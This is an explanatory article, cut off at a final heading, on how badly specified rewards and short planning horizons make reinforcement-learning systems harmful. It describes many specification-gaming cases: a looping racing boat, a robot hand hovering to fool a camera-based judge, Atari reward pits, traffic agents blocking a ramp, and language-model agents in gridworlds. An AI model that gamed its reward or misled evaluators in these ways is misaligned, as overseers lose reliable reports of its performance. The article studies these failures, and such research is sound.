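# Badly specified objectives and short planning horizons as causes of harm in machine-learning systems

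## Rewards, value functions and planning horizons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Engineers use it to train systems such as game-playing programs, robot controllers and chatbots. Before training starts, someone has to decide what earns reward and how far ahead consequences count. A mistake in either decision can produce a harmful system even when the training works perfectly. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper from the University of California, Berkeley, treats these as separate design choices with separate risks, which it calls "defining rewards" and "scoping the horizon".

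### The Markov decision process

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward function, which assigns a reward to each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects what happens next.

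Sutton and Barto (2018) illustrate the model with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The example is in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. The robot has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, return to its base and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1, and recharging earns 0. Searching brings in more cans than waiting but drains the battery. If the battery runs out, somebody has to rescue the robot, which earns a reward of −3.

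The textbook doesn't specify the probabilities. Suppose searching collects an average of 2 cans per step and waiting collects 0.5. Suppose also that 20% of searches started with a high battery leave it low, and 40% of searches started with a low battery end in a rescue.

A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state; formally, π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Which policy is best depends on how the designer adds up reward over time. The usual sum is the discounted return,

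$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. The value function of a policy is the return to expect from a given state if the robot follows that policy from there on:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

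Sutton and Barto call an agent with γ = 0 "myopic" because it considers only the next reward. On a low battery, the myopic robot can get 0.5 by waiting, 0 by recharging and, on average, 0 by searching (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3). So it waits, and since waiting doesn't charge the battery, it waits forever. At γ = 0.9, waiting forever is worth 5 and recharging in order to search again is worth about 15, so the robot recharges. In this small example, recharging becomes the better choice at a γ of only about 0.26.

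For tasks that never end there is an alternative to discounting, the average reward per step:

$$\bar r_\pi = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T]$$

Under the average-reward criterion, a late reward counts as much as an early one. The robot that recharges gets an average of about 1.67 cans per step, compared with 0.5 for the one that waits. *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward* (Naik, 2024) develops learning algorithms for this criterion and describes it as under-studied. Most work uses discounting instead.

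### Reward and value

The value of a state includes future rewards as well as the immediate one. For example, a robot earns no reward for recharging, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the state it is in just before recharging has a value of 15. The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists confusing reward with value as the first of its practical pitfalls.

Reward functions and value functions are easy to confuse because people discussing AI informally often use "value function" to mean whatever a system is built to value. A "badly specified value function" in that sense is technically a badly specified reward function. In the technical sense, a value function follows from the reward function, the policy, the environment and the discount factor, so designers don't specify it directly, and a learning system usually has to estimate it from experience. The word "objective" avoids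 this ambiguity.

A designer can cause harm by rewarding a state for its value, meaning the future reward it is expected to lead to. In Sutton and Barto's chess example, a program should be rewarded for winning and not for taking pieces, because it might otherwise find a way to take pieces even if it loses the game. Designers add such rewards because a reward that arrives only when the whole task is done (a sparse reward) gives a learner little guidance, and extra rewards for intermediate steps (reward shaping) speed up learning.

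Giving a small reward to a means to an end can make an agent behave very badly, at least in the three-state MDP that *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs to show this. The agent spends most of its time in a common state that earns 0. From there it can move to a stepping stone, which earns −1, and then to the goal, which earns a large reward M and leads back to the common state. Suppose M is 100 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. An agent that keeps going round then earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer changes the stepping stone's reward to 5, a twentieth of M, because it leads to the goal. Under the new reward function, going round earns about 1.03 per step and staying on the stepping stone forever earns 5, so the best policy is to stay there. Under the original reward function,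 that policy earns −1 per step, the worst possible result in this MDP.

The criterion here is average reward, so the horizon is infinite and the fault lies entirely in the reward. Marklund and colleagues prove the result only for this example, but they expect similar problems wherever rewarding states are hard to revisit and useful but unrewarding states are easy to stay in. They also show that the mistake can arise when a reward function is learned from people's choices. People choose partly based on what they expect to happen later, but a common learning method treats their choices as if only immediate reward mattered, so the learned function includes value as well as reward.

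### What a horizon does

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 10 now or 15 after ten steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the later reward has a present value of 5.2, so the agent prefers the 10. With γ = 0.99, its present value is 13.6, so the agent prefers to wait. The preference changes at about γ = 0.96. The rewards and the learning algorithm are the same in both cases, so the choice depends only on γ, a number in the training set-up.

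The horizon is the number of steps ahead over which consequences count. With discounting it is roughly 1/(1−γ), or 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. (A reward of 1 at every step, forever, adds up to exactly 1/(1−γ).) Rewards count for gradually less the further away they are. A reward at the horizon still counts for about a third of its full value, but one far beyond it counts for almost nothing. In *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022) point out that at γ = 0.99, a common setting for simulated robots, a reward of 1 a thousand steps away is worth about 0.00004. Their tasks last up to 2,000 steps.

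A longer planning horizon can move an agent's behaviour further from what the designer wants. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent chooses between two branches by their discounted value. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, so its value is 50γ − 50γ², where γ is the discount factor. When γ is below about 0.28, left is better because the 50 is discounted too heavily. Between 0.28 and 0.72, right is better because the 50 counts for more while the −50 is still heavily discounted. Above 0.72, left is better again. If the designer cares about the undiscounted total, which is 10 on the left and 0 on the right, lengthening a very short horizon makes this agent worse before it makes it better.

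The best horizon length also varies with the task. In grid mazes, Samiei and colleagues got the best results with horizons of 16 to 32 steps when the agent had to gather many small rewards, and 128 steps when one large reward disappeared after a time limit. Designers also have practical reasons to keep horizons short, since long ones take a lot of computation to train on and make learning unstable. According to Li and colleagues, deep reinforcement learning practitioners nearly always discount future rewards, even when the true goal is an undiscounted sum.

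### Two errors, and plain failure to learn

A system's true objective is what its designers or the people it affects want, even if nobody has written it down. The system almost always optimises a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that objective. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the proxy in the code) and the revealed specification (what the system actually does).

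The first error is misspecification, where the reward function differs from the true objective in a way that can change which behaviour is best. Some differences are harmless. For instance, adding the same constant to every reward in a never-ending task doesn't change the ranking of policies. Scoring well on the objective as written while failing its purpose is usually called specification gaming or reward hacking. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game circled for points and never finished. The second error is a horizon too short to include consequences that matter. How long the horizon needs to be depends on the task. γ = 0.3 would have been enough for the can-collecting robot, but γ = 0.99 is far too low for a payoff a thousand steps away.

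The robot can illustrate all four combinations. Its true objective is an office without empty cans, and a reward of 1 per can picked up is a good proxy as long as the robot can't put cans back. Suppose it can tip out its bin of ten cans in one step and gather them up in the next, using very little battery. The designer can reward only cans that are new to the bin, which keeps the objective right, or every pick-up, which makes it wrong.

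| | Adequate horizon (γ = 0.9) | Short horizon (γ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Right objective** (new cans only) | Searches, recharges, searches again | Searches until the battery is low, then waits for good |
| **Wrong objective** (every pick-up) | Tips out the bin and refills it endlessly, for 5 "cans" per step | Searches, then waits for good; never tips out the bin |

The robot with both errors never tips out the bin because tipping brings no immediate reward. Its short horizon hides the flaw in its reward. If an engineer saw the robot idling on a low battery and raised γ to 0.9, it would stop idling but start tipping out the bin. A short horizon does not protect against misspecified rewards that arrive immediately.

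A badly specified objective and a short planning horizon both differ from a failure to optimise, where the system does badly because it hasn't learned its task. Evaluators can test for this failure by scoring the system on its own written objective, at its own discount factor. If another policy would score clearly higher, the system hasn't learned its task well enough, even if the objective or the horizon is also wrong.

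Li and colleagues found problems with both long and short horizons in one set of experiments. In their hardest test of the horizon, a simulated robot had to visit 15 zones before any of them expired. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, did worse at γ = 1, which matched the true goal exactly, than at γ = 0.99, because the returns over so many steps varied too much for it to estimate values well. A modified PPO that predicted the spread of returns as well as their mean did much better at γ = 1, and on this task clearly beat the discounted version. Another method, which used a hand-made abstraction of the task, beat the discounted policy on the undiscounted total but lost to it on the discounted one. The discounted policy did well on the total it was trained to maximise, which differed from the true goal.

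*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts accidents into those that come from a wrong objective, from an objective that takes too many resources to evaluate often, and from bad behaviour during learning. Rudner and Toner note that a system with a good objective can still do harm for reasons outside this scheme, such as a malicious designer.

### Controlled settings

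To tell these failures apart, experimenters need a measurement of the true objective, which they usually lack outside the laboratory. In a controlled setting (a game, a simulator or a test bench), they can compute the true objective, or a close substitute, alongside the proxy. They can also reset everything and run it again with one thing changed.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a suite of such settings on grids of at most ten by ten cells. Each has a visible reward function and a hidden performance function, which scores what the designers want. In one, the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step, and a box stands in the way. The shorter route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, and a longer route leaves it movable. The visible reward ignores the box, but the hidden score deducts 10 if it ends up in the corner.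 The team tested two learning agents across the suite. Both became quite good at earning the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden score wherever it differed from the reward.

Leike and colleagues accept the objection that it is unfair to judge an agent by a rule it never sees, but they reply that real deployments are likely to be unfair in the same way.

The objection is stronger when the agent is a language model. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned the gridworlds into text. One of them has a tile that brings a visible punishment only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini scored 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden one. But all four models took the short path across the tile whether or not the supervisor was there, and the prompts did not describe the rewards. The result therefore seems to reflect ignorance of the penalty at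 least as much as exploitation of the supervisor's absence. The training runs are stronger evidence. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, it rose, the hidden score did not improve and the gap widened. A good hidden score can also mislead. One model did very well in a test of whether agents accept being switched off, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off-switch tile for an object to collect.

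Newer test environments more closely resemble office work. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) pairs five gridworlds with text scenarios such as a database migration and a compliance review. How long a test runs limits which problems it can reveal. Rudner and Toner worry most about misspecifications that become apparent only over long periods or at large scale, but an episode in the original gridworlds ends after at most 100 steps.

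## The boat race: rewards for progress that replaced the goal

CoastRunners is a computer game about a boat race. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. In 2016, OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark for testing reinforcement learning systems on racing games. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) says the team assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

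The trained agent learned to score without finishing the race. In an isolated lagoon, three targets reappeared some time after a boat knocked them over. The agent drove in a large circle there, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored more than a boat can by completing the course normally, and on average 20% more than human players.

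The agent had learned its task well by the measure it was trained on, and the fault was in the reward. A longer planning horizon would not have helped, since the agent earns more in total by looping than by completing the course. A shorter one would not have given it a reason to finish either, because the points came from the targets. The comparison with human players is weak evidence about racing skill, because the humans were presumably trying to win the race.

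OpenAI suggested three remedies. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race. People could rate the agent's play, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling. An agent could also train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward for this one, which would probably favour finishing.

The post also explains how the last of these could fail. An agent that has played many racing games with a small penalty for driving off the road might treat leaving the road as a minor matter even where the stakes are higher. A neural network that computes the reward may also give high reward to situations that match no sensible goal. Two years later, an experiment that combined imitation with human feedback in Atari games ran into this second problem.

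### A bicycle, a block and a robot hand

A simulated bicycle went round in circles for a similar reason in 1998. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent trained first to balance and then to ride to a target 1,000 metres away. The agent learned to balance without intermediate rewards. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a Danish magazine article about the work, reports that the only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over, and that the agent fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

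Randløv and Alstrøm at first added a reward for riding the bicycle towards the target, with no penalty for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward while it headed towards the target and losing nothing while it headed away. Marklund and colleagues describe the bicycle as circling its goal, but in the original passage, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, it circles its starting point. The mechanism is the same in both versions, since the target was so far away that the agent could collect the reward by circling almost anywhere.

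*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a well-known catalogue from DeepMind, describes about 60 cases like these. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. In another, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object, and a person judged from a camera image whether it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. In a third, a simulated robot was meant to learn to walk, but a bug in the simulator let it hook its legs together and slide along the ground.

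Changing the planning horizon would not have fixed any of these cases. For example, flipping the red block and stacking it both raise its bottom face, so a reward for raising that face cannot distinguish between them at any discount factor.

Krakovna and colleagues compiled the catalogue by merging existing lists and adding contributions from other AI researchers, so it contains only behaviour that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. Nobody counted the training runs without specification gaming, so the catalogue can't show how often it occurs. It also can't show which kinds are most frequent, because a robot sliding along on its side is easier to notice and more fun to report than a small distortion in a score. Krakovna and colleagues call these behaviours common, but their list is good evidence only that they are varied and occur with very different rewards and tasks.

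### A loop against a finish line

In CoastRunners, looping earned more reward than completing the course, so the agent would have looped under any long planning horizon. In games that also reward finishing, whether the agent loops or finishes can depend on the discount factor.

Suppose that a loop pays 1 point now and another point every ten steps after that, for as long as the agent keeps going round. Finishing pays 20 points once, fifty steps from now, and ends the game. With a discount factor of γ, the two options are worth

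$$V_{\text{loop}} = 1 + \gamma^{10} + \gamma^{20} + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^{10}}, \qquad V_{\text{finish}} = 20\,\gamma^{50}$$

| Discount factor | Approximate horizon | Loop | Finish | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 1.5 | 0.1 | Loop |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 10.5 | 12.1 | Finish |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 100 | 19 | Loop |

At γ = 0.9, the finish is so far beyond the horizon that its 20 points are worth almost nothing. At γ = 0.99, it is worth about 12 points, or 60% of its full value, while the points from the loop are still discounted quickly enough to total less than that. At γ = 0.999, the finish is worth nearly its full 20 points, but about a hundred trips round the loop now count too.

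Finishing is the better choice only when γ is between about 0.965 and 0.992, or horizons of roughly 28 to 130 steps. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 would therefore make the agent stop looping and finish, but the reward function would still be wrong. An engineer who saw this change might mistakenly conclude that the horizon had been the whole problem. If the engineer later raised γ above this range, perhaps because a new version of the game had more distant rewards, the looping would come back.

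The range of discount factors that work also depends on the track. If the finish were a hundred steps away instead of fifty, looping would give a higher discounted return than finishing at every discount factor, so no choice of horizon would produce the behaviour the designer wants.

Increasing the reward for finishing helps only up to a point. On the original fifty-step track, the reward would have to be about 300 points at γ = 0.9, 106 at γ = 0.999 and more than 1,000 at γ = 0.9999 to make finishing worth more than looping. As γ approaches 1, the value of the loop grows past any fixed reward. A time limit works better here. If the game ended after 150 steps and the agent didn't discount at all, the loop would pay 15 points and finishing would pay 20. But a time limit is also a horizon, and at 200 steps the two would pay the same.

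Lengthening the horizon therefore fixes the failure at γ = 0.9 but causes the one at γ = 0.999, and shortening it does the reverse. Neither change is safe while the agent can repeatedly collect a reward for progress.

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Intermediate rewards speed up learning, but they can also make looping more rewarding than reaching the goal. Klassen's slides give an example with a row of four positions leading to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal, with no discounting. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so an agent that goes back and forth gains 1 point every two steps. If it does this forever, it earns more than it would by reaching the goal. Designers can avoid this by giving intermediate rewards in a form that makes looping worthless.

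The solution is to take the 3 points away when the agent moves back. The designer can number the positions 0, 3, 6 and 9 and have each move add the new number minus the old one. A step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4. Going back and forth therefore loses 2 points every two steps, as it did before the designer added the extra points.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general method called potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to each state. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives the ordinary reward plus

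$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. The added rewards almost all cancel when the agent sums them. Take a sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ in a task that never ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The first move adds γΦ(s₁), the second subtracts the same amount, and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

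For a loop of k steps that comes back to s₀, the added rewards sum to −(1 − γᵏ)Φ(s₀), which is zero without discounting. If rewards are discounted and the potential is positive, each lap slightly reduces the agent's total reward, and an endless series of laps reduces it by Φ(s₀), the same amount as any other policy.

Ng and colleagues proved that this form always preserves the best policies, and that it is the only form guaranteed to do so if the designer assumes nothing about how the environment works. They trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards of other forms. Klassen adds that potential-based rewards also preserve policies that are nearly the best, which matters because training rarely finds the best one.

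Potential-based shaping still requires a correct underlying reward. Krakovna and colleagues explain the boat race as shaping that wasn't potential-based, which is right in that the targets gave points again on every lap. But a potential alone would not have made the boat finish, because if all rewards come from a potential, every policy has the same return and finishing is no better than drifting. The designer would also have had to reward finishing, which OpenAI had assumed the score would do.

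The potential also has to be a function of the state, so the state has to include whatever the designer wants to reward. Klassen recounts an experiment by Ng and colleagues in which an agent has to pick up numbered flags on a grid in the right order and then reach a goal. The designer can reward each flag only because the state includes which flags the agent already has.

A badly chosen potential doesn't change which policy is best, but it may not help the agent find that policy. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, V\*, which gives the expected return from each state under the best policy. With Φ = V\*, the best action in every state has an expected reward of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. An agent could then choose correctly by looking only one step ahead, because the potential already accounts for later rewards.

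A designer who knew V\* would already have solved the problem, so in practice the potential is an estimate. In the experiments on a simple grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, the potential was the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

### When the reward mixes in value

The value function makes a good potential, but using it directly as the reward can make the agent do worse. In Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, the stepping stone has a true reward of −1. An agent that instead receives a reward of 5 for being there stays there, and its true average reward falls from about 0.97 to −1 per step.

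Let M be the reward for reaching the goal, and let ε be the probability per step of leaving the common state, where the agent usually waits. Staying on the stone becomes the best policy once the stone's reward exceeds εM/(1+ε). With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, as before, this threshold is about 0.99, so a reward of 5 is much more than enough.

Marklund and colleagues define the mistake as a mixture of the true reward r and the value function V\*:

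$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

Here β, between 0 and 1, measures how much value is mixed into the reward. Rescaling r̂ or adding a constant to it makes no difference. Because the criterion is average reward, V\* measures how much better it is to start in one state than in another. If the common state has a value of 0, the stepping stone's value is about 97 and the goal's is about 99. The two are close because the goal is only one step from the stone.

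The example is so fragile because mixing in just over 2% of the value function raises the stone's reward from −1 to 0.99, which is enough to keep the agent there. The reward of 5 corresponds to mixing in about 6%.

The theorem generalises this to any degree of mixing. For any fixed positive lower bound on β, however small, the agent ends up on the stepping stone if M is large enough and ε is small enough. For β = 0.1, the proof shows that an M above 900 and an ε below about 0.033 are sufficient. The agent's true average reward is then −1.

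The example is so sensitive because of two properties. The agent can't revisit the goal often, because reaching it leads back to a long wait, and it can stay on the stepping stone, which has a high value but a reward well below average. Marklund and colleagues give a hypothetical example with both properties, an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, and then builds up to longer periods. If the learned reward function gives reward for short periods of resistance, the system can keep collecting it from a patient who never gets better, whereas a cured patient would stop coming and the rewards would end.

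A shorter horizon would have prevented the failure in the three-state example. Suppose the agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, and the stone gives a reward of 5 and the goal 100. At γ = 0.9, staying on the stone forever is worth 50, while moving on gives 5 now and 100 on the next step, worth at least 95, so the agent moves on. It prefers to stay only when γ is above about 0.96, where the small rewards it can expect from staying outweigh the one large reward. Unlike in the environment with the loop and the finish line, even an agent with a very short horizon reaches the goal from the stone, because the goal is only a step away.

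Potential-based shaping would also have worked. Under the average-reward criterion, using V\* as the potential rewards the agent for arriving at the stepping stone but adds nothing while it stays there, so each step it stays still earns −1. The agent gets the same information about which states are promising, but it can't collect extra reward indefinitely by staying in one.

We don't yet know how far the theorem applies outside this example. Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem about environments with the two properties to future work, and they think their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real systems. People's expectations may distort a real reward function without making it an exact weighted average of reward and value.

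### Learning the mixture from people's choices

Designers who can't write down a good reward function often train one on human judgments instead. People compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a neural network called a reward model learns to assign rewards that account for their choices. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. If R(h) is the sum of the rewards in clip h, the assumed probability of choosing clip h over clip h′ is

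$$P(h \text{ over } h') = \frac{e^{R(h)}}{e^{R(h)} + e^{R(h')}}$$

People don't always choose this way. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives the example of a robot on a grid with treasure in one corner. If the robot doesn't reach the treasure in either of two clips, both contain zero reward, and the formula predicts that people will be indifferent between them. But most people would choose the clip in which the robot moves towards the treasure. The reward model can fit that choice only by assigning reward to squares near the treasure.

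Marklund and colleagues assume that a person judges a clip by the reward in it plus the value of the state where it ends. In the simple case they work out, each pair of clips starts in the same state and lasts one step. The reward of the starting state is the same for both clips and cancels out, so the choice depends only on the values of the two end states. With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the reward model learns the value function up to a constant, which means that β in the mixture is 1.

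In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, this produces the worst possible policy whenever M is above about 1.01. Going to the goal is worthwhile only if M is above 1, so the learned reward works in almost no case. Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the model learns a mixture of the two.

One remedy is to change the assumption. Van Roy describes a model that scores each clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state, and learns both the reward and value functions from the same choices. The agent can then optimise the reward and ignore the value. Marklund and colleagues accept that future systems may be able to separate the two, but warn that doing so perfectly may be too difficult. In their example, a small amount of value left in the reward is enough to do serious damage.

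### The agent on the ladder

Their main example from practice is an Atari experiment that combined imitation with human feedback. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. Each agent first imitated an expert's play and then trained on a reward model, which learned from comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons. In every game except Private Eye, at least one version of the method beat pure imitation.

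The team froze finished reward models and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the original ones. During training, the reward predicted by the model rose while the actual game score collapsed.

Marklund and colleagues describe an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge, based on a video that Ibarz and colleagues published. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward is high while the agent climbs, and the agent then stays on the top rung instead of continuing toward the key. Marklund and colleagues think both of their conditions hold here. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can earn the reward for completing it only once, but it can stay on the ladder indefinitely.

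The behaviour matches their theory well, but it isn't clear that the reward for the ladder came from human foresight. In most of the experiments, a program, not a person, compared the clips using the true score, and it didn't consider what might happen next. The team froze the reward model from the best of several runs, and only one run per game used human labels, so the frozen models probably learned from the program's comparisons.

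The expert demonstrations may be a better explanation. In some versions of the method, the team automatically labelled clips of expert play as better than clips of the agent's early attempts. A reward model trained on those labels would learn to reward whatever experts do, including climbing ladders, even when climbing them earns no points. That would still be rewarding a means to an end, but the labelling rule would have mixed the two.

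The runs with human labels are better evidence that people mix value into their judgments. Ibarz and colleagues hired contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning and told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. But they found from the labels that the annotator preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. These labels created what they called "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating useless behaviour instead of exploring.

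Human labels gave clearly worse results than the program's labels in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The paper attributes this to the annotators' attempts at shaping and, in Montezuma's Revenge, also to the game's sensitivity to labelling errors. Human labels gave better results in Beamrider, probably because the same kind of shaping happened to help.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. In their normal procedure, the agent and the reward model train together while an annotator keeps comparing new clips of the agent's behaviour. When the agent starts to exploit a mistake in the reward, clips of that behaviour soon appear among the comparisons, the annotator marks them down and the reward model changes. Performance sometimes dropped temporarily, especially when the labels contained many errors. The correction also depends on the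 annotator recognising the problem from a clip of less than two seconds, which is too short to show, for example, that an agent standing on a ladder never leaves it.

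## Traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators: harm that grows with capability

The boat race and bicycle examples each involve one agent exploiting one reward, so they can't show whether a more capable agent would do more or less harm. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this by training agents of different ability on the same flawed rewards and scoring each agent on both the flawed reward and the true objective. The more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true objective.

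### Four simulators and nine proxies

In the traffic simulator, the trained policy sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among a larger group of simulated human drivers. In the epidemic simulator, based on data from Austin, Texas, the policy receives test results each day and tightens, relaxes or keeps the social distancing rules, which have five levels. In the insulin simulator, it receives the blood glucose level of a patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes and sets a dose. The fourth environment is the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies.

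For each simulator, the team wrote a reward function to represent the true objective, and proxies that differ from it in one of three ways. Some proxies include the right considerations but weight them wrongly. Others measure the wrong concept, such as average speed instead of travel time. One has the wrong scope, because it measures traffic only near a junction.

| Simulator | True objective | Proxy | Error | Did true reward fall? | Suddenly? |
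|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | As above | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | As above | Average speed instead of commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | As above | Speed near the merge only | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Low health, economic and political costs | Too little weight on health | Weights | No | No |
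| Epidemic | As above | Leaves out political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points, with smooth movement | Too little weight on smoothness | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | As above | Adds a penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Low cost to the patient | Low health risk | Concept | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to a fall in true reward. This happened with one of the four proxies with wrong weights and three of the four with wrong concepts, but nine hand-picked proxies are too few to show which kind of error is most dangerous. Pan and colleagues' definition of scope also covers measuring over too short a time, so a short horizon would count as a scope error, but none of the nine proxies tests this.

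The team varied capability mainly by changing the neural network's parameter count by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks aren't always more capable, so the team also tried other measures. When the cars could choose their acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. More testing in the epidemic simulator slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, the table lists the proxy with too little weight on smoothness as harmless, but longer training under it first raised and then lowered the true reward. The count of five therefore depends partly on how one measures capability.

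### The car that doesn't merge

In the clearest case, the policy controls cars on a ramp that leads onto a busy highway. The proxy is the average speed of all the cars, which seems like a reasonable substitute for short commutes. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the highway traffic did not have to slow down. The average speed went up because the highway cars greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, but the average commute became much longer because the people on the ramp were stuck.

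Suppose ten cars are on the highway at 30 metres per second and one car is at the end of the ramp. If it merges, everyone slows to 24, which is then the average speed. If it stays on the ramp, ten cars drive at 30 and one at 0, for an average of 27.3. With these speeds, the proxy is higher when the car stays on the ramp whenever there are more than four cars on the highway. Over a three-kilometre stretch, everyone takes 125 seconds if the car merges. If it doesn't, it never arrives, and the other ten save 25 seconds each.

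A short horizon would hide this flaw, as it did with the can-collecting robot. Suppose merging takes ten seconds to slow the other cars. The average speed would then rise at first, because one more car is moving, and fall later. With one step per second, an agent would merge if its discount factor γ were below about 0.91 and stay on the ramp if γ were higher. If the reward were based on commute time, a longer horizon would help, because the penalty for leaving a car on the ramp grows every second.

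### Sudden changes

With four of the five harmful proxies, the agent's behavior changed qualitatively at a certain network size, where the proxy reward rose sharply and the true reward fell sharply. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions.

Gradual improvement can produce a jump like this because an agent follows whichever plan scores best. Suppose that merging always gives an average speed of 24, while blocking the ramp gives 22 for a clumsy agent and 27 for a skilful one. As agents improve, they keep merging until blocking would score more than 24, and then they switch to blocking.

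This makes extrapolation from weaker systems unreliable. Tests on agents below the threshold give little warning, and at the threshold the proxy score improves, which may be the only score available outside a simulator. A high correlation between proxy and true reward is also weak reassurance. Pan and colleagues found positive correlations in nearly every case they measured, including cases where the agent exploited the proxy. The exception was average speed in merging traffic, where the correlation was negative.

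The epidemic and insulin results are less clearly examples of harm. The larger epidemic networks tightened the rules earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Their true reward fell because it included an assumed political penalty for imposing rules while few people were visibly ill. A health ministry might still prefer that policy.

In the insulin simulator, the larger networks reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the treatment costs more than it saves if avoiding one visit takes more than about 4,200 extra units. That is a loss for a patient who can barely afford insulin, but many others would choose the safer treatment. The traffic case is stronger evidence because the proxy and the true objective were both meant to capture how well the road gets people where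 they are going.

In Riverraid, more capable agents did better. The proxy rewarded the plane for surviving with as little shooting as possible. Larger networks survived much longer, so they passed more checkpoints, which earn points. However, some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

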